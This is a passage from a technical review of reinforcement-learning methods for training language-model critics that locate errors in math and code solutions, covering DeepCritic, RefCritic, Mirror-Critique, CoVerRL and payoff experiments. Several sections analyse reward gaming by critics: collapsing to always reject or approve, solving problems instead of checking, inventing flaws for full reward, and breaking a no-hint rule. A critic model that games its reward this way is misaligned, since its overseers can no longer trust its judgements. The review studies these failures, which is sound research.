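The supervised stage gives the largest gain, 20 points, and brings the 7B model almost to the 54.6 scored by the 72B model that generated its training data. Reinforcement learning adds another 9.4 points with automatic labels and 13.0 with human ones. The critic trained on automatic labels merely matches DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model of the same size that scores 63.4 without special training as a critic.

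The last gap, between 63.5 and 67.1, has more than one possible cause. The human-labelled set probably has better labels, but it is also almost three times as large. Both runs went through their data twice, so the run with human labels trained on about 636 batches and the run with automatic labels on about 222. The human-labelled set also comes from the same source as the stage-one critiques and one of the six test sets. A run on 14,200 of the human-labelled items would have separated the effect of size from that of label quality, but the paper does not include one.

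The gap is much smaller than the one between Math-Shepherd and the step-scoring model trained on PRM800K, but both DeepCritic runs had already learned from human-labelled solutions in stage one. The score of 63.5 therefore shows that automatic labels can extend the training of a critic that started on human labels, but not that they can replace human labels altogether.

### Accuracy on erroneous and clean solutions

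F1 can rise even if the critic gets worse on one class, so the two accuracies are more informative here. The table gives them in percent, before reinforcement learning and after each run.

| Test set | Erroneous, before RL | Erroneous, automatic labels | Erroneous, human labels | Clean, before RL | Clean, automatic labels | Clean, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR-GSM8K | 55.3 | 65.4 | 66.2 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 92.9 |
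| PRM800K | 35.0 | 45.4 | 49.6 | 76.3 | 72.5 | 76.3 |
| GSM8K | 43.5 | 56.5 | 60.9 | 92.7 | 94.3 | 94.3 |
| MATH | 47.0 | 57.4 | 64.3 | 87.7 | 77.3 | 84.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 32.8 | 49.8 | 52.3 | 76.7 | 68.4 | 72.9 |
| Omni-MATH | 30.2 | 45.8 | 48.0 | 75.1 | 64.3 | 71.0 |

Accuracy on erroneous solutions rose by 10 to 20 points on every set in both runs, so the pull towards "no error" does not appear. That pull would have raised accuracy on clean solutions while accuracy on erroneous ones stalled or fell. Accuracy on clean solutions rose on the two grade-school sets but fell on MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, which means more false alarms on those three. With automatic labels, the share of clean Omni-MATH solutions that the critic got wrong grew from 25% to 36%.

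These figures count a missed error and a flag on the wrong step as the same failure, so they don't separate the gain from flagging more of the erroneous solutions from the gain from locating the error more accurately.

The class mix may explain why the pull is absent. In the PRM800K test set, 22% of solutions are clean (586 clean and 2,078 erroneous). If the human-labelled training items had a similar mix, always answering "no error" would have earned an average reward of only 0.22, and the clean share would have been close to the 23% break-even point in the earlier five-step example. However, selecting items by number of steps could have changed the mix.

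The automatic set may push the critic in the other direction on hard problems. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct usually fails even after correct steps, the labelling rule discards the clean solutions, because they need a success rate above one half at every step. It also discards most of the erroneous solutions, except those labelled as wrong at step 1. A critic trained on the remaining solutions could learn to associate difficulty with error. This would fit the larger fall in clean accuracy on hard problems after training on automatic labels, although mislabelled valid steps would have a similar effect.

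Exact match favors "no error" when the critic's suspicion is spread over several steps, and a majority vote among eight critiques should favor it too if they flag different steps. Voting raised the average F1 of the critic trained on human labels from 67.1 to 70.5. Accuracy on erroneous solutions rose on all six sets, including from 52.3% to 59.8% on OlympiadBench. The critiques must therefore agree on the right step often enough to outvote "no error" in many cases.

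### What the supervised start may contribute

Stage one could also have protected the critic from collapse by making an honest attempt earn more reward than giving the same answer every time. The accuracies on the PRM800K test set give a rough estimate of the average exact-match reward at two class mixes.

| Share of clean solutions | Untrained model | After stage one | Always "no error" |
|---|---|---|---|
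| 22% | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

On half-clean data, the untrained model would earn slightly less than a critic that never flags anything, so training could increase its reward just by making it flag less often. After stage one, the critic earns more than this baseline on both data mixes.

Starting from a better model also leaves fewer groups in which every critique fails. If the untrained model had the same 15.2% chance of success on every erroneous solution, 27% of its groups of eight would receive no reward. At the 35.0% it reached after stage one, about 3% would. Both figures are too low because real solutions vary in difficulty, but the share of groups without reward should still fall after stage one.

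The paper does not test this explanation. Both reinforcement learning runs start from the model that finished stage one, and no run starts from the untrained model for comparison. Since the training data probably contained many more erroneous solutions than clean ones, the untrained model might have avoided collapse as well.

In June 2025 the team used the project's code repository, RUCBM's *DeepCritic* (2025), to announce two more runs on the same data, with settings that should make collapse less likely. The team added a KL penalty and an entropy term, which encourages varied output, and doubled the group size to sixteen. It also raised top-p, a sampling setting, from 0.9 to 1.0. At 0.9, the model samples only from the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. If "right" has more than 90% of the probability when the model writes its judgement of a step, the model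 cannot write "wrong", and the group may contain no flag to reinforce. At 1.0, the model can still sample unlikely judgements.

The average F1 rose to 69.1 with human labels and 64.4 with automatic ones. RUCBM changed all four settings at once, so the gain cannot be attributed to any one of them. The new run on automatic labels did worse than the old one on the two hardest sets, by 3.3 points on OlympiadBench and 2.3 on Omni-MATH.

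### Is the labelled step where the solution fails?

A critic can match its labels without being useful if the labelled steps are not the ones that ruin solutions, so one practical test is whether a solver can use the critiques to repair its work. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 74.0% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and 77.2% after revising the solutions that the trained critic had flagged. The revisions corrected 4.6% of all answers and turned another 1.4% from right to wrong. With the untrained model as critic, the score fell to 72.2%. The trained critic also helped Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a solver ten times the critic's size, improve from 77.0% to 82.0%.

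Repair does not measure the value of the step index alone, because the solver also receives the written critique, which may contain part of the answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B often continued past the first error to solve the problem, despite the instruction to stop there. The smaller solver reached 80.0% with its critiques, and Yang and colleagues list that result separately for this reason.

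*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports a test in which the solver sees no critique. The researchers took 800 failed answers by Qwen3-1.7B to problems it mostly gets wrong, and had another model flag the first error in each. Qwen3-1.7B then retried each problem four times from just before the flagged step and four times from just after it. If the flagged step caused the failure, including it should lower the success rate.

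| Choice of step | Success from just before | Success from just after |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the decision model | 13.3% | 6.9% |
| Flagged by the ordinary judge | 10.6% | 6.1% |
| Random | 9.1% | 9.7% |

The decision model has 26 billion parameters and returns a probability for each step without writing a critique. The ordinary judge is the language model from which it was built. Including the step that the decision model flagged cut the success rate by about half, while including a random step made no clear difference. The decision model had no training on step labels, yet the same one-question method scores 76.4 on ProcessBench, ten points above DeepCritic. So the decision model both matches human labels well and finds steps that do harm. Nobody has reported whether including the steps that DeepCritic flags also lowers the success rate.

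The random step is a fairly easy control to beat because it will usually miss the error in a long solution. The ordinary judge is a harder control to beat. On the answers that both models flagged, the drop was 1.6 points larger for the decision model (95% interval 0.1 to 3.1), so its advantage is small and uncertain. The small model still succeeded in 6.9% of attempts after the flagged step, either because it repaired the error or because the flag was wrong.

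This test relies on continuations, as DeepCritic's automatic labelling does, so it too will mistake a valid step for an error if the work that follows is too hard for the solver. With success rates this low, DeepCritic's rule would also leave at least four in five of these failures unlabelled, apart from supposed errors at step 1, which are exempt from it. The rule requires more than half the continuations from just before the error to succeed, which means at least three out of four attempts. If the average success rate is 13.3%, no more than 18% of the answers can meet that requirement.

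## RefCritic: reward for the verdict, with no step labels

DeepCritic needs the index of the first error for every training solution, and automatic labelling gets some of these indexes wrong. *RefCritic*, from July 2025, trains a critic without these labels. The critic earns reward for a correct verdict on the whole solution and, late in training, for critiques that help another model correct its answer. A program can compute both rewards from the reference answer to the problem. Neither reward measures whether the critic identifies the correct step as the error.

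### Data and supervised start

The team trained two critics, one from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and one from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model (R1-Qwen-14B below). The original models acted as solvers, which wrote the solutions and later tried to correct them.

The problems came from NuminaMath-1.5, which contains about 900,000. The team removed duplicates, unsolvable problems, proofs and multiple-choice questions, along with any problem that a 7B model solved in all or none of eight attempts, which left about 120,000. The solver wrote eight solutions to each remaining problem, and the team kept at most one with a right answer and one with a wrong answer.

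Pairing the solutions gives a roughly even split between correct and incorrect ones, so the verdict reward favours neither answer. It also stops the critic from earning reward by rejecting every solution to a hard problem, because most problems appear once with each label. But the labels depend only on the final answer, so some solutions labelled "correct" contain a wrong step.

Before reinforcement learning, each critic learned to imitate about 10,000 critiques by a 32B reasoning model. The team had filtered out critiques that gave the wrong verdict, broke the instructions or risked revealing the answer. On the 2025 AIME, an American competition, this training raised the Qwen critic's verdict accuracy from 51.8% to 80.6%. But the solver's accuracy rose only from 14.4% before any critique to 15.0% after revision. The 80.6% is also less impressive than it looks, because a critic that rejected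 every solution would have scored about 86% if 14.4% of the test solutions were right.

### The two rewards

Let c be 1 if the solution's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let ĉ be the critic's verdict. The total reward is

$$R = R_j + \lambda R_r, \qquad R_j = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \hat c = c\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$R_r = \begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{m}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{I}[y_i = a] & \text{if } c = \hat c = 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

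The second term is the refinement reward. When the critic correctly rejects a solution, the solver reads the critic's suggestions and makes m = 8 new attempts, y₁ to y₈. The reward is the share of these attempts that reach the reference answer a. This term is always zero for a critique of a correct answer.

The weight λ was 0 for the first 600 training steps and 1 for the next 300. The team delayed the refinement reward because it takes a lot of compute. Each step uses 128 solutions with eight critiques each, so if half the solutions are wrong, the solver may have to write up to 4,096 new attempts.

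With λ at 1, always rejecting earns more on average than always approving, because the solver sometimes corrects itself after an empty critique. GRPO's rescaling removes most of this advantage, for the same reason that class weights cancel. The differences between critiques of the same wrong solution remain, as in this invented group of eight:

| Critiques | Verdict | Refinements that succeed | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
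|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | "Correct" | None attempted | −1.73 | −1.64 |
| 3 | "Wrong" | 25% | +0.58 | +0.18 |
| 3 | "Wrong" | 75% | +0.58 | +0.91 |

The refinement reward also provides a signal when all eight critiques reject a wrong solution, where the verdict reward alone provides none. Some of that signal will be noise. If every critique gave the solver a 30% chance of success, the observed success rate would still vary by about 16 points between critiques, and GRPO would scale these chance differences up to full-sized advantages.

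### Localization results

The team compared its critics with others on ProcessBench. These are average F1 scores over the four subsets.

| Critic | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, prompted | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted | 60.2 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 61.9 |
| R1-Qwen-14B, prompted | 68.8 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 63.3 |
| DeepCritic-7B | 65.6 |
| RefCritic from Qwen2.5-14B | 68.0 |
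| RefCritic from R1-Qwen-14B | 77.1 |

The two RefCritic models score 18.3 and 8.3 points higher than the models they were trained from. Both also beat DeepCritic and ThinkPRM, which used step labels, but these comparisons are rough because DeepCritic is half the size and R1-Qwen-14B outscores both DeepCritic and ThinkPRM without any critic training.

RefCritic writes its critiques in prose, without a step index. For every critic evaluated, the team therefore gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct each critique and the solution, but not the problem, and had it identify the step that the critic had judged wrong. Because Qwen had the solution, it may sometimes have supplied a location that a vague critique lacked.

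During reinforcement learning, the average critique grew from about 500 to 3,500 tokens for the Qwen critic and from 3,000 to 8,000 for the R1 critic. The team takes this as a sign of more detailed checking, but it could also mean that the critics had started solving the problems themselves.

The table has no row for the critics after supervised training alone, so some of the gain may come from imitating the 32B model. F1 can also rise when only the verdicts improve. A critic that flags 60% of erroneous solutions and names the right step in 70% of those it flags has an accuracy of 42% on erroneous solutions. If it learns to flag 85% and still names the right step in 70% of those, its accuracy rises to about 60%. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) classifies missed errors separately from rejections that name the wrong step, but *RefCritic* does not.

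### Why a verdict reward can improve localization

A critic often reaches the right verdict by finding a faulty step. On the cosine problem from ProcessBench, a critic that tests the identity in step 2 finds that it fails and rejects the solution, while a critic that skims the solution may accept it. GRPO gives every token in a critique the same advantage, so rewarding the correct verdict also reinforces the test that led to it.

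RefCritic combines several kinds of training, so it is not a clean test of rewarding only the verdict. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test. Its critic reasons in writing, labels every step and then judges the final answer, and only that final judgement earns reward. The critic was trained on 3,200 solutions, without supervised training first or a reward for refinement. Average ProcessBench F1 rose from 63.8 to 77.7 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and from 60.3 to 85.2 for the thinking version. When the instruct model had to label the steps without reasoning first, training added only 0.7 points.

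Fan and colleagues support the mechanism with an inequality:

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\;\ge\; H(D\mid R)\;-\;H_b(P_e)\;-\;H(D\mid Y,R)$$

The left side is the information that the written reasoning Z adds about the true step labels Y, beyond what the model's internal representation R held before it began to write. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the true verdict D given R. The second is the entropy of the critic's error rate, which is small when its verdicts are nearly always right. The last is the uncertainty about the verdict that remains once the step labels are also known. The reasoning must therefore add information about the steps when the verdict is hard to predict from R alone, the critic is usually right, and the step labels largely determine the verdict.

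However, whether a solution contains an error is itself information about its step labels. Reasoning that contained only the correct verdict would satisfy the inequality, so the proof does not show that the critic finds the right step, and the evidence for that comes from experiments.

*RL Tango* (2025) tested the idea earlier on an artificial task, joining the last letters of a list of words, where a program can check each step. A critic rewarded for its verdict and for following the output format also became better at judging individual steps. The conditions were ideal, since each step is trivial to check and any mistake makes the answer wrong. On ProcessBench, the paper's 7B critic scored only 43.9. Training also required class weights to stop the critic from marking every solution as wrong.

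The link is weaker where steps do not determine the outcome. A software agent can fail because it never took a necessary action, even if none of the steps it took was wrong. On agent tasks, Fan and colleagues measured average gains of 2.5 to 5.4 points in first-error accuracy.

### Solving the problem instead of checking the solution

A critic can also reach the right verdict by solving the problem itself. On the cosine problem, it can work out that n is 152, see that the solution says 28, and answer "wrong". The verdict reward is then 1 whichever step it blames.

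Suppose such a critic solves 80% of problems and its own wrong answers almost never match the solution's. It approves 80% of right answers and rejects nearly all wrong ones, so on balanced data it earns an average verdict reward of 0.90. If every solution has five steps and the critic blames one at random, it names the erroneous step only 20% of the time, and its F1 is 32.

RefCritic's scores of 68 and 77 are too high for a critic that does nothing else. The critic could still use a mixed strategy, solving the problem first and then looking for the point where the given solution departs from its own. It would then locate errors well on problems it can solve and poorly on the rest.

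RefCritic's prompt tells the critic not to solve the problem or reveal the answer, but neither reward enforces this rule. The refinement reward may even encourage the critic to break it, since strongly hinting at the answer is a reliable way to help the solver. The paper does not report how often the trained critics break the rule.

Fan and colleagues tested whether their critics had improved because they had become better at mathematics. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to solve problems, its score on the 2026 AIME rose from 53.3% to 55.8%, but its ProcessBench F1 fell from 63.8 to 62.8. The critic trained from the same model stayed at 53.3% on the AIME and gained 13.9 points on ProcessBench, so better problem-solving does not explain its gain. The critic could still have learned to use its existing ability more often, by solving each problem before judging it.

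In the same study, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly became better at judging final answers, but its ProcessBench F1, which measures how well it locates errors, peaked early and then fell. A version of this model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved on both measures. Fan and colleagues suggest that the weaker model learned to detect wrong solutions without checking their steps. They recommend stopping training when verdict accuracy levels off and critiques start getting shorter, a rule that needs no step labels.

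A critic is more likely to take the shortcut if solving is easier than checking. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), eight models answered between 16% and 99% of questions correctly, as judged by GPT-5.4. Their verdicts on answers agreed with GPT-5.4's at least 88% of the time, so even the weak solvers could apparently judge answers they could not have produced. *Hard2Verify* (2025) also finds checking easier, because models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is weak evidence, since a checker that approved every step would match the share written correctly.

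### What the ablations separate

The team varied λ for the Qwen critic and measured the solver's accuracy after one round of critique and revision. Two rows show a second training phase that continues from the first.

| Training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 |
| Verdict reward | 18.5 | 19.1 | 51.4 |
| Both rewards from the start | 19.5 | 21.4 | 54.3 |
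| Verdict reward, then more of the same | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
| Verdict reward, then both | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |

The last two rows give the fairest comparison because they differ only in the second-phase reward. The refinement reward adds 1.6, 1.3 and 2.1 points. The verdict reward alone added 4.6, 6.5 and 7.0 points to the supervised model, which is between 74% and 83% of the total gain on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

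Even these figures do not isolate the quality of the feedback. The solver revises only the solutions that the critic rejects, so better verdicts raise the score by keeping correct solutions from being revised. The team did not run a control in which the R1 critic received a second phase of verdict reward. Adding the refinement reward raised that critic's AIME 2025 score from 55.1 to 56.3 but slightly lowered its other two scores.

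The ablations do not include ProcessBench, so they leave open whether the refinement reward helps or harms localization. They also include no run with the refinement reward alone. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tried this with a 3B critic on grade-school problems. They tested three versions:

- **Final correctness** pays 1 if the solver's answer is right after revision.
- **Improvement** subtracts the correctness of the original answer from that.
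- **Correction** pays 1 for fixing a wrong answer but only 0.2 for keeping a right one.

The first two made the critic too cautious, so it left errors uncorrected. Their similarity makes sense because the subtraction is the same for every critique of a given solution. The third made the critic too aggressive, and the solver changed more right answers to wrong ones. In all three runs, the critic became better at judging one class and worse at the other.

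Xi and colleagues therefore trained on verdicts first and added the refinement reward later. In the second stage, they kept the verdict reward and penalized the critic for moving away from the first-stage model. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) found that, for critics of generated web pages, the same order worked better than using either reward alone or mixing both from the start. Both results support RefCritic's schedule, although neither study measures whether the critic names the right step.

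### The choice between verdict labels and step labels

Verdict labels are attractive mainly because they are cheap. RefCritic drew on 120,000 problems without paying anyone to read a solution. Fan and colleagues reached 85.2 with 3,200 solutions, which suggests that even 120,000 problems may be more than necessary. Verdict labels also avoid disputes about where one step ends and the next begins, or whether to blame a step that a later one repairs. The prompt in *OPV* (2025), for instance, has to include a note that a solution may introduce a false root and later dismiss it.

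However, a verdict reward can penalize good criticism. If a solution reaches the right answer through a false step, a critic that finds the step and rejects the solution earns 0. Such solutions are common in Omni-MATH, so they could also be common in olympiad-level training data.

A critic can also earn full reward for a false objection, as it can under exact match. Two annotators examined 60 critiques from Fan and colleagues' instruct-model critic, which scores 77.7 on ProcessBench. The critic named the right step in 47 critiques, but its explanation was accurate in only 38 of those 47.

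Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, faced this problem with proofs, which their critic scores 0, 0.5 or 1. The critic could get full reward for giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. They trained a second model to rate whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score, and multiplied the critic's reward by that rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of scoring accuracy. The same model supplied both these ratings and the reward, so part of the rise may come from the critic learning to write what that model rates highly.

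*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) goes back to expert labels for its proof critics. A judge model compares the critic's objections with the expert's and gives 1 for an exact match, 0.75 for a basic match, 0.5 for a poor match and 0 for a wrong verdict. A critic that rejects a flawed proof for the wrong reason still earns half the reward.

Gan and colleagues conclude from their ProcessBench results that step annotations remain particularly important for finding errors. Their models score steps directly, however, and verdict labels seem to work much better when the critic reasons in writing. Fan and colleagues trained both kinds of critic on outcome labels from the same 4B base model. Their best direct-scoring method reached 45.3 with 197,000 solutions, while their written critic reached 77.7 with 3,200. Neither Fan and colleagues nor the RefCritic team trained the same written critic on the same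 solutions with an exact-match reward, so neither study measures how much step labels would help such a critic.

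## Mirror-Critique: a critic that learned to reject everything

RefCritic's training data had roughly equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so its verdict reward favoured neither answer. In one Mirror-Critique experiment, Yang, Guo and colleagues (*Critique to Verify*, 2025) left the training data unbalanced, with about three-quarters of the solutions wrong, and the critic soon tended to call every solution wrong. Mirror-Critique is separate from DeepCritic, although both lead authors are called Yang.

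### Data and reward

The team started from Qwen2.5-Math base models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. It first trained a solver by reinforcement learning, then used the solutions the solver wrote during training as material for the critic.

The base models could not write usable critiques and instead repeated the instructions or the solution. The team therefore had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write examples for them to imitate. It was given a reference solution, which it was told not to mention, and ended each critique with "True" or "False" to judge the final answer of the solution under review. The team kept only critiques with the right verdict. Human checkers read samples of 30 and found that 77% to 80% of the critiques were also accurate in their content.

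In the reinforcement learning stage, the critic generated 16 critiques of each solution. A program gave each critique a reward of 1 if its final "True" or "False" matched the label. The team computed advantages as in Dr. GRPO and removed the KL penalty.

### The collapse and why it pays

When about 75% of the solutions are wrong, a critic that always answers "False" earns an average reward of about 0.75. Yang and colleagues report that the critic quickly shifted towards answering "False" for everything. They then sampled right and wrong solutions 1:1, and the problem disappeared. In the balanced run of the 7B critic, both the reward and the F1 score on training data rose gradually.

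A critic with some skill can still earn more by rejecting everything. Suppose it approves 60% of right solutions and rejects 70% of wrong ones. On the uneven data it earns 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.675, less than the 0.75 for rejecting everything. On balanced data the same critic earns 0.65, more than the 0.50 for a constant answer.

Approving a solution earns more expected reward than rejecting it only if the solution is more likely right than wrong. When a quarter of solutions are right, the critic needs evidence at least three times as likely to come from a right solution as from a wrong one. A weak critic seldom has evidence that strong, so rejecting nearly everything is close to its best policy. The supervised stage may have made this worse, because its critiques also contained more "False" verdicts than "True" ones.

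### Results of the balanced run

For the main experiments, the team balanced the classes and kept only question-solution pairs with an accuracy rate below 60%, so that the critic would pay more attention to correct answers that only a minority of the solver's attempts reach.

At test time, the solver writes 16 solutions to a problem and the critic writes 16 critiques of each. Each solution's answer gets a vote of weight w + 0.15, where w is the share of its critiques that approve it. The paper also reports an honesty score, which gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. For this score, the system declines when the average approval of the winning answer is below 0.20.

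These rules determine what a fully collapsed critic would score. If every w is 0, all votes have equal weight, so the result is an ordinary majority vote. The system would also decline every question and score 0 on honesty. The last row of the table gives these calculated values, and the other rows give the paper's averages over five benchmarks.

| Critic | Accuracy, 1.5B | Honesty, 1.5B | Accuracy, 7B | Honesty, 7B |
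|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (majority vote) | 55.7 | 11.4 | 61.8 | 23.6 |
| Supervised training only | 55.5 | 20.5 | 62.2 | 30.2 |
| Balanced reinforcement learning | 58.2 | 32.7 | 63.0 | 31.3 |
| Always "False" (calculated) | 55.7 | 0 | 61.8 | 0 |

Balanced training clearly helped the small critic, which scored 2.7 points higher in accuracy and 12.2 points higher in honesty than its supervised version. The 7B critic gained only 0.8 and 1.1 points, which could be due to chance.

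On hard problems, the honesty score favours a critic that rejects everything. The systems with balanced critics scored −13.3 and −26.7 on the 2024 AIME, so declining every question would have done better. A test set with mostly wrong answers can therefore hide the collapse that training on mostly wrong solutions causes.

The evidence for the collapse is one experiment in an appendix. The paper reports no repeat runs and no test scores for the collapsed critic. It also reports no results at other class mixes, so it does not show how uneven the data must be before the critic collapses. The result does agree with the arithmetic and with the similar problem in *RL Tango*. Mirror-Critique does not test whether the critic can locate an error.

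### CoVerRL's argument for equal numbers

Pan and colleagues give a mathematical reason for the equal numbers of checks in CoVerRL. They have no reference answers, so they treat the most common answer to a problem as right and the least common as wrong.

Let p₊ be the probability that the critic approves a solution labelled right, and p₋ the probability that it approves one labelled wrong. For the right solution the average verdict reward is p₊, with standard deviation

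$$\sigma_+ = \sqrt{p_+(1-p_+)}$$

After GRPO's normalisation, the expected update from this solution has the same form as in Bay and Yearick's formula:

$$\sigma_+\left(\nabla\log p_+ - \nabla\log(1-p_+)\right)$$

Pan and colleagues treat the two gradients as exact opposites, which turns this into 2σ₊∇log p₊. The same steps for the wrong solution give −2σ₋∇log p₋. If there are equal numbers of both and σ₊ and σ₋ are about equal, the total is proportional to

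$$2\sigma\left(\nabla\log p_+ - \nabla\log p_-\right)$$

This has the same form as the update in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Here, training makes approval of the right solution more likely relative to approval of the wrong one.

The derivation assumes that the critic is about equally good on both classes and that every group has the average statistics, which ignores silent groups. It also treats the two gradients as opposites, which is exact only when the probability is 0.5. At 0.9, one gradient is nine times as large as the other. This approximation is unnecessary because the difference of the two gradients is the gradient of the log-odds, x = log(p/(1 − p)). For a two-way verdict, the total is then exactly σ₊∇x₊ − σ₋∇x₋. The match with DPO is still loose because DPO compares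 two answers to the same prompt, and the two solutions here are different prompts.

The log-odds version also shows how the class mix causes a collapse. Each verdict depends partly on a general leaning that affects all solutions alike. Suppose a critic approves 40% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones, so σ₊ is 0.49 and σ₋ is 0.40. On balanced data, right solutions push the leaning towards approval with a strength of 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.245, and wrong ones push it towards rejection with a strength of 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20, so the critic becomes slightly more willing to approve. When 75% of solutions are wrong, the strengths are 0.12 and 0.30, and the critic moves towards rejecting everything.

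Pan and colleagues add that the updates concentrate on solutions that are difficult for the critic, which they call an auto-curriculum. If the critic approves right solutions 95% of the time and wrong ones 50% of the time, σ₊ is 0.22 and σ₋ is 0.50, so the wrong solutions have more than twice the weight. But σ measures how much the critic's verdicts vary, which does not always match difficulty. A type of wrong solution that the critic approves 99% of the time has a weight of only 0.10, although the critic misjudges it most often. The weighting comes from GRPO's formula and applies at any class mix, so it is not a benefit of balancing.

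### The missing ablation

CoVerRL's closest test of balancing is a comparison on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a baseline that did not balance the checks. The baseline combined labels from majority voting with an existing method for checking and revising answers. It collapsed in the same direction as Mirror-Critique, until it approved almost no right answers and rejected nearly 100% of wrong ones. The same model also solved the problems, and its final accuracy dropped from about 45% to almost nothing.

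Pan and colleagues blame the lack of balance. They argue that solutions that reach the majority answer tend to resemble each other while wrong ones vary, so the model learns the features of wrong solutions too well. However, the baseline also used PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, instead of GRPO. The paper's ablations remove other parts of the method one at a time, but none removes balancing alone.

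With balancing, a Qwen3-1.7B critic went from rejecting about 22% of wrong solutions to nearly 50%, while still rejecting only about 5% of right ones. It avoided the collapse but still missed about half the errors. Even with balancing, when the team switched off the model's extended reasoning, its checks shrank within 100 steps from over 500 tokens to bare verdicts such as "The answer is wrong".

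### Payoffs instead of class mix

A trainer can also change how much each verdict earns. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested this with critics of short Python functions. Half the functions were correct and half contained one deliberate bug. The critic could answer "correct", or answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails.

The critic receives a reward of r for a failing input that a program confirms. It receives b for every "correct" verdict, even on a buggy function, because these verdicts are not checked. The setting imitates real tests, which can prove that code is wrong but not that it is right. A critic of mathematical solutions is in the same situation when its labels miss an error, because it is then rewarded for answering "no error" on a flawed solution.

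Let p be the rate at which the critic's failing inputs turn out to be valid. On a buggy function, reporting a bug earns pr on average and "correct" earns b, so the basic prediction is that bug reports survive if

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

This comparison leaves out the correct functions, where "correct" is the right answer and each update makes that verdict more common everywhere. With this effect included, a training step makes the critic more likely to report bugs in buggy functions when

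$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1+\kappa, \qquad \kappa = s\,\frac{W_o}{W_t}$$

Here p̃ is the average of p, with more weight on functions the critic is undecided about. W_o and W_t measure how many correct and buggy functions, respectively, the critic is still undecided about. Each function counts as h(1 − h), where h is the probability that the critic calls it buggy. The factor s measures how strongly an update on a correct function changes the verdict on buggy ones, relative to an update on another buggy function. It was 0.89 for one of the two code models and 0.99 for the other, so their verdicts on the two classes moved almost together. The class mix enters through W_o/W_t, since more correct functions in the data mean a stronger pull towards "correct".

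At the start of training, the threshold for pr/b was about 2.1 for both models. It falls towards 1 as the critic settles its verdicts on correct functions. The theory therefore predicts that runs with pr/b between 1 and 2.1 will report fewer bugs at first and recover later, as long as the critic still makes some bug reports for training to reinforce.

The table gives results in percent at the last evaluation. The "coder" is a 3B model from the Qwen2.5-Coder family, and Phi is Phi-3.5-mini.

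| pr/b | Coder: bugs reported | Coder: correct functions approved | Phi: bugs reported | Phi: correct functions approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66 | 80 | 65 | 74 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 100 | 3 | 100 |
| 1.25 | 39 | 97 | 49 | 94 |
| 2.00 | 74 | 79 | 66 | 78 |
| 3.00 | 93 | 45 | 87 | 52 |

The runs at 0.95 collapsed into approving everything, whereas Mirror-Critique's critic learned to reject everything. At 1.25, the coder had almost entirely stopped reporting bugs by step 20 and was still recovering at step 100.

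Bottman and Oblomkov also tested the basic prediction on logic puzzles and on grade-school problems where the model could decline to answer. Across seven conditions, no run with pr/b above 1 collapsed. Below 1 the prediction was less exact, because training can raise p while bug reports, or their equivalents, are still common enough to learn from. On the logic puzzles, five of nine runs below the threshold avoided collapse when the reward depended on a check of the model's evidence. All nine matching runs with random rewards of the same average collapsed.

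The clearest evidence on class mix comes from one extra run. When the coder trained only on buggy functions at pr/b = 1.25, it called every function buggy by step 30, including all the correct ones. With the same payoffs and both classes in the data, it called none of them buggy at that step. This comparison also has only one seed, but the two runs differed in little besides the mix.

A collapsed model may still tell the classes apart. Before training, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the internal activations of a model for the logic puzzles. In ten models that later collapsed, this classifier still ranked a random pair of puzzles from the two classes correctly 92% to 99% of the time. Training appears to have moved the threshold between the model's verdicts while preserving the information behind them.

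### Paying too much for bugs

The reward for bug reports can only be raised so far, because raising it also pushes the critic towards calling correct functions "buggy". Bottman and Oblomkov predicted from measurements made before training that this push would dominate when pr/b exceeded about 2.15 to 2.2.

After training at a ratio of 2, both models approved about as many correct functions as before. At a ratio of 3, they approved only about half. The coder's approval rate fell to 13% by step 30, then partly recovered. These results are consistent with the predicted limit, but with only one run per model at each ratio, they do not show exactly where it lies.

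Youden's index J, the approval rate on correct functions minus the approval rate on buggy ones, distinguishes better judgement from a greater readiness to flag. For the coder, it rose from 0.46 before training to 0.53 at a ratio of 2, then fell to 0.38 at 3. For Phi, the corresponding values were 0.39, 0.44 and 0.39. Compared with before training, the highest payoff raised both critics' false-alarm rates at least as much as their bug-detection rates.

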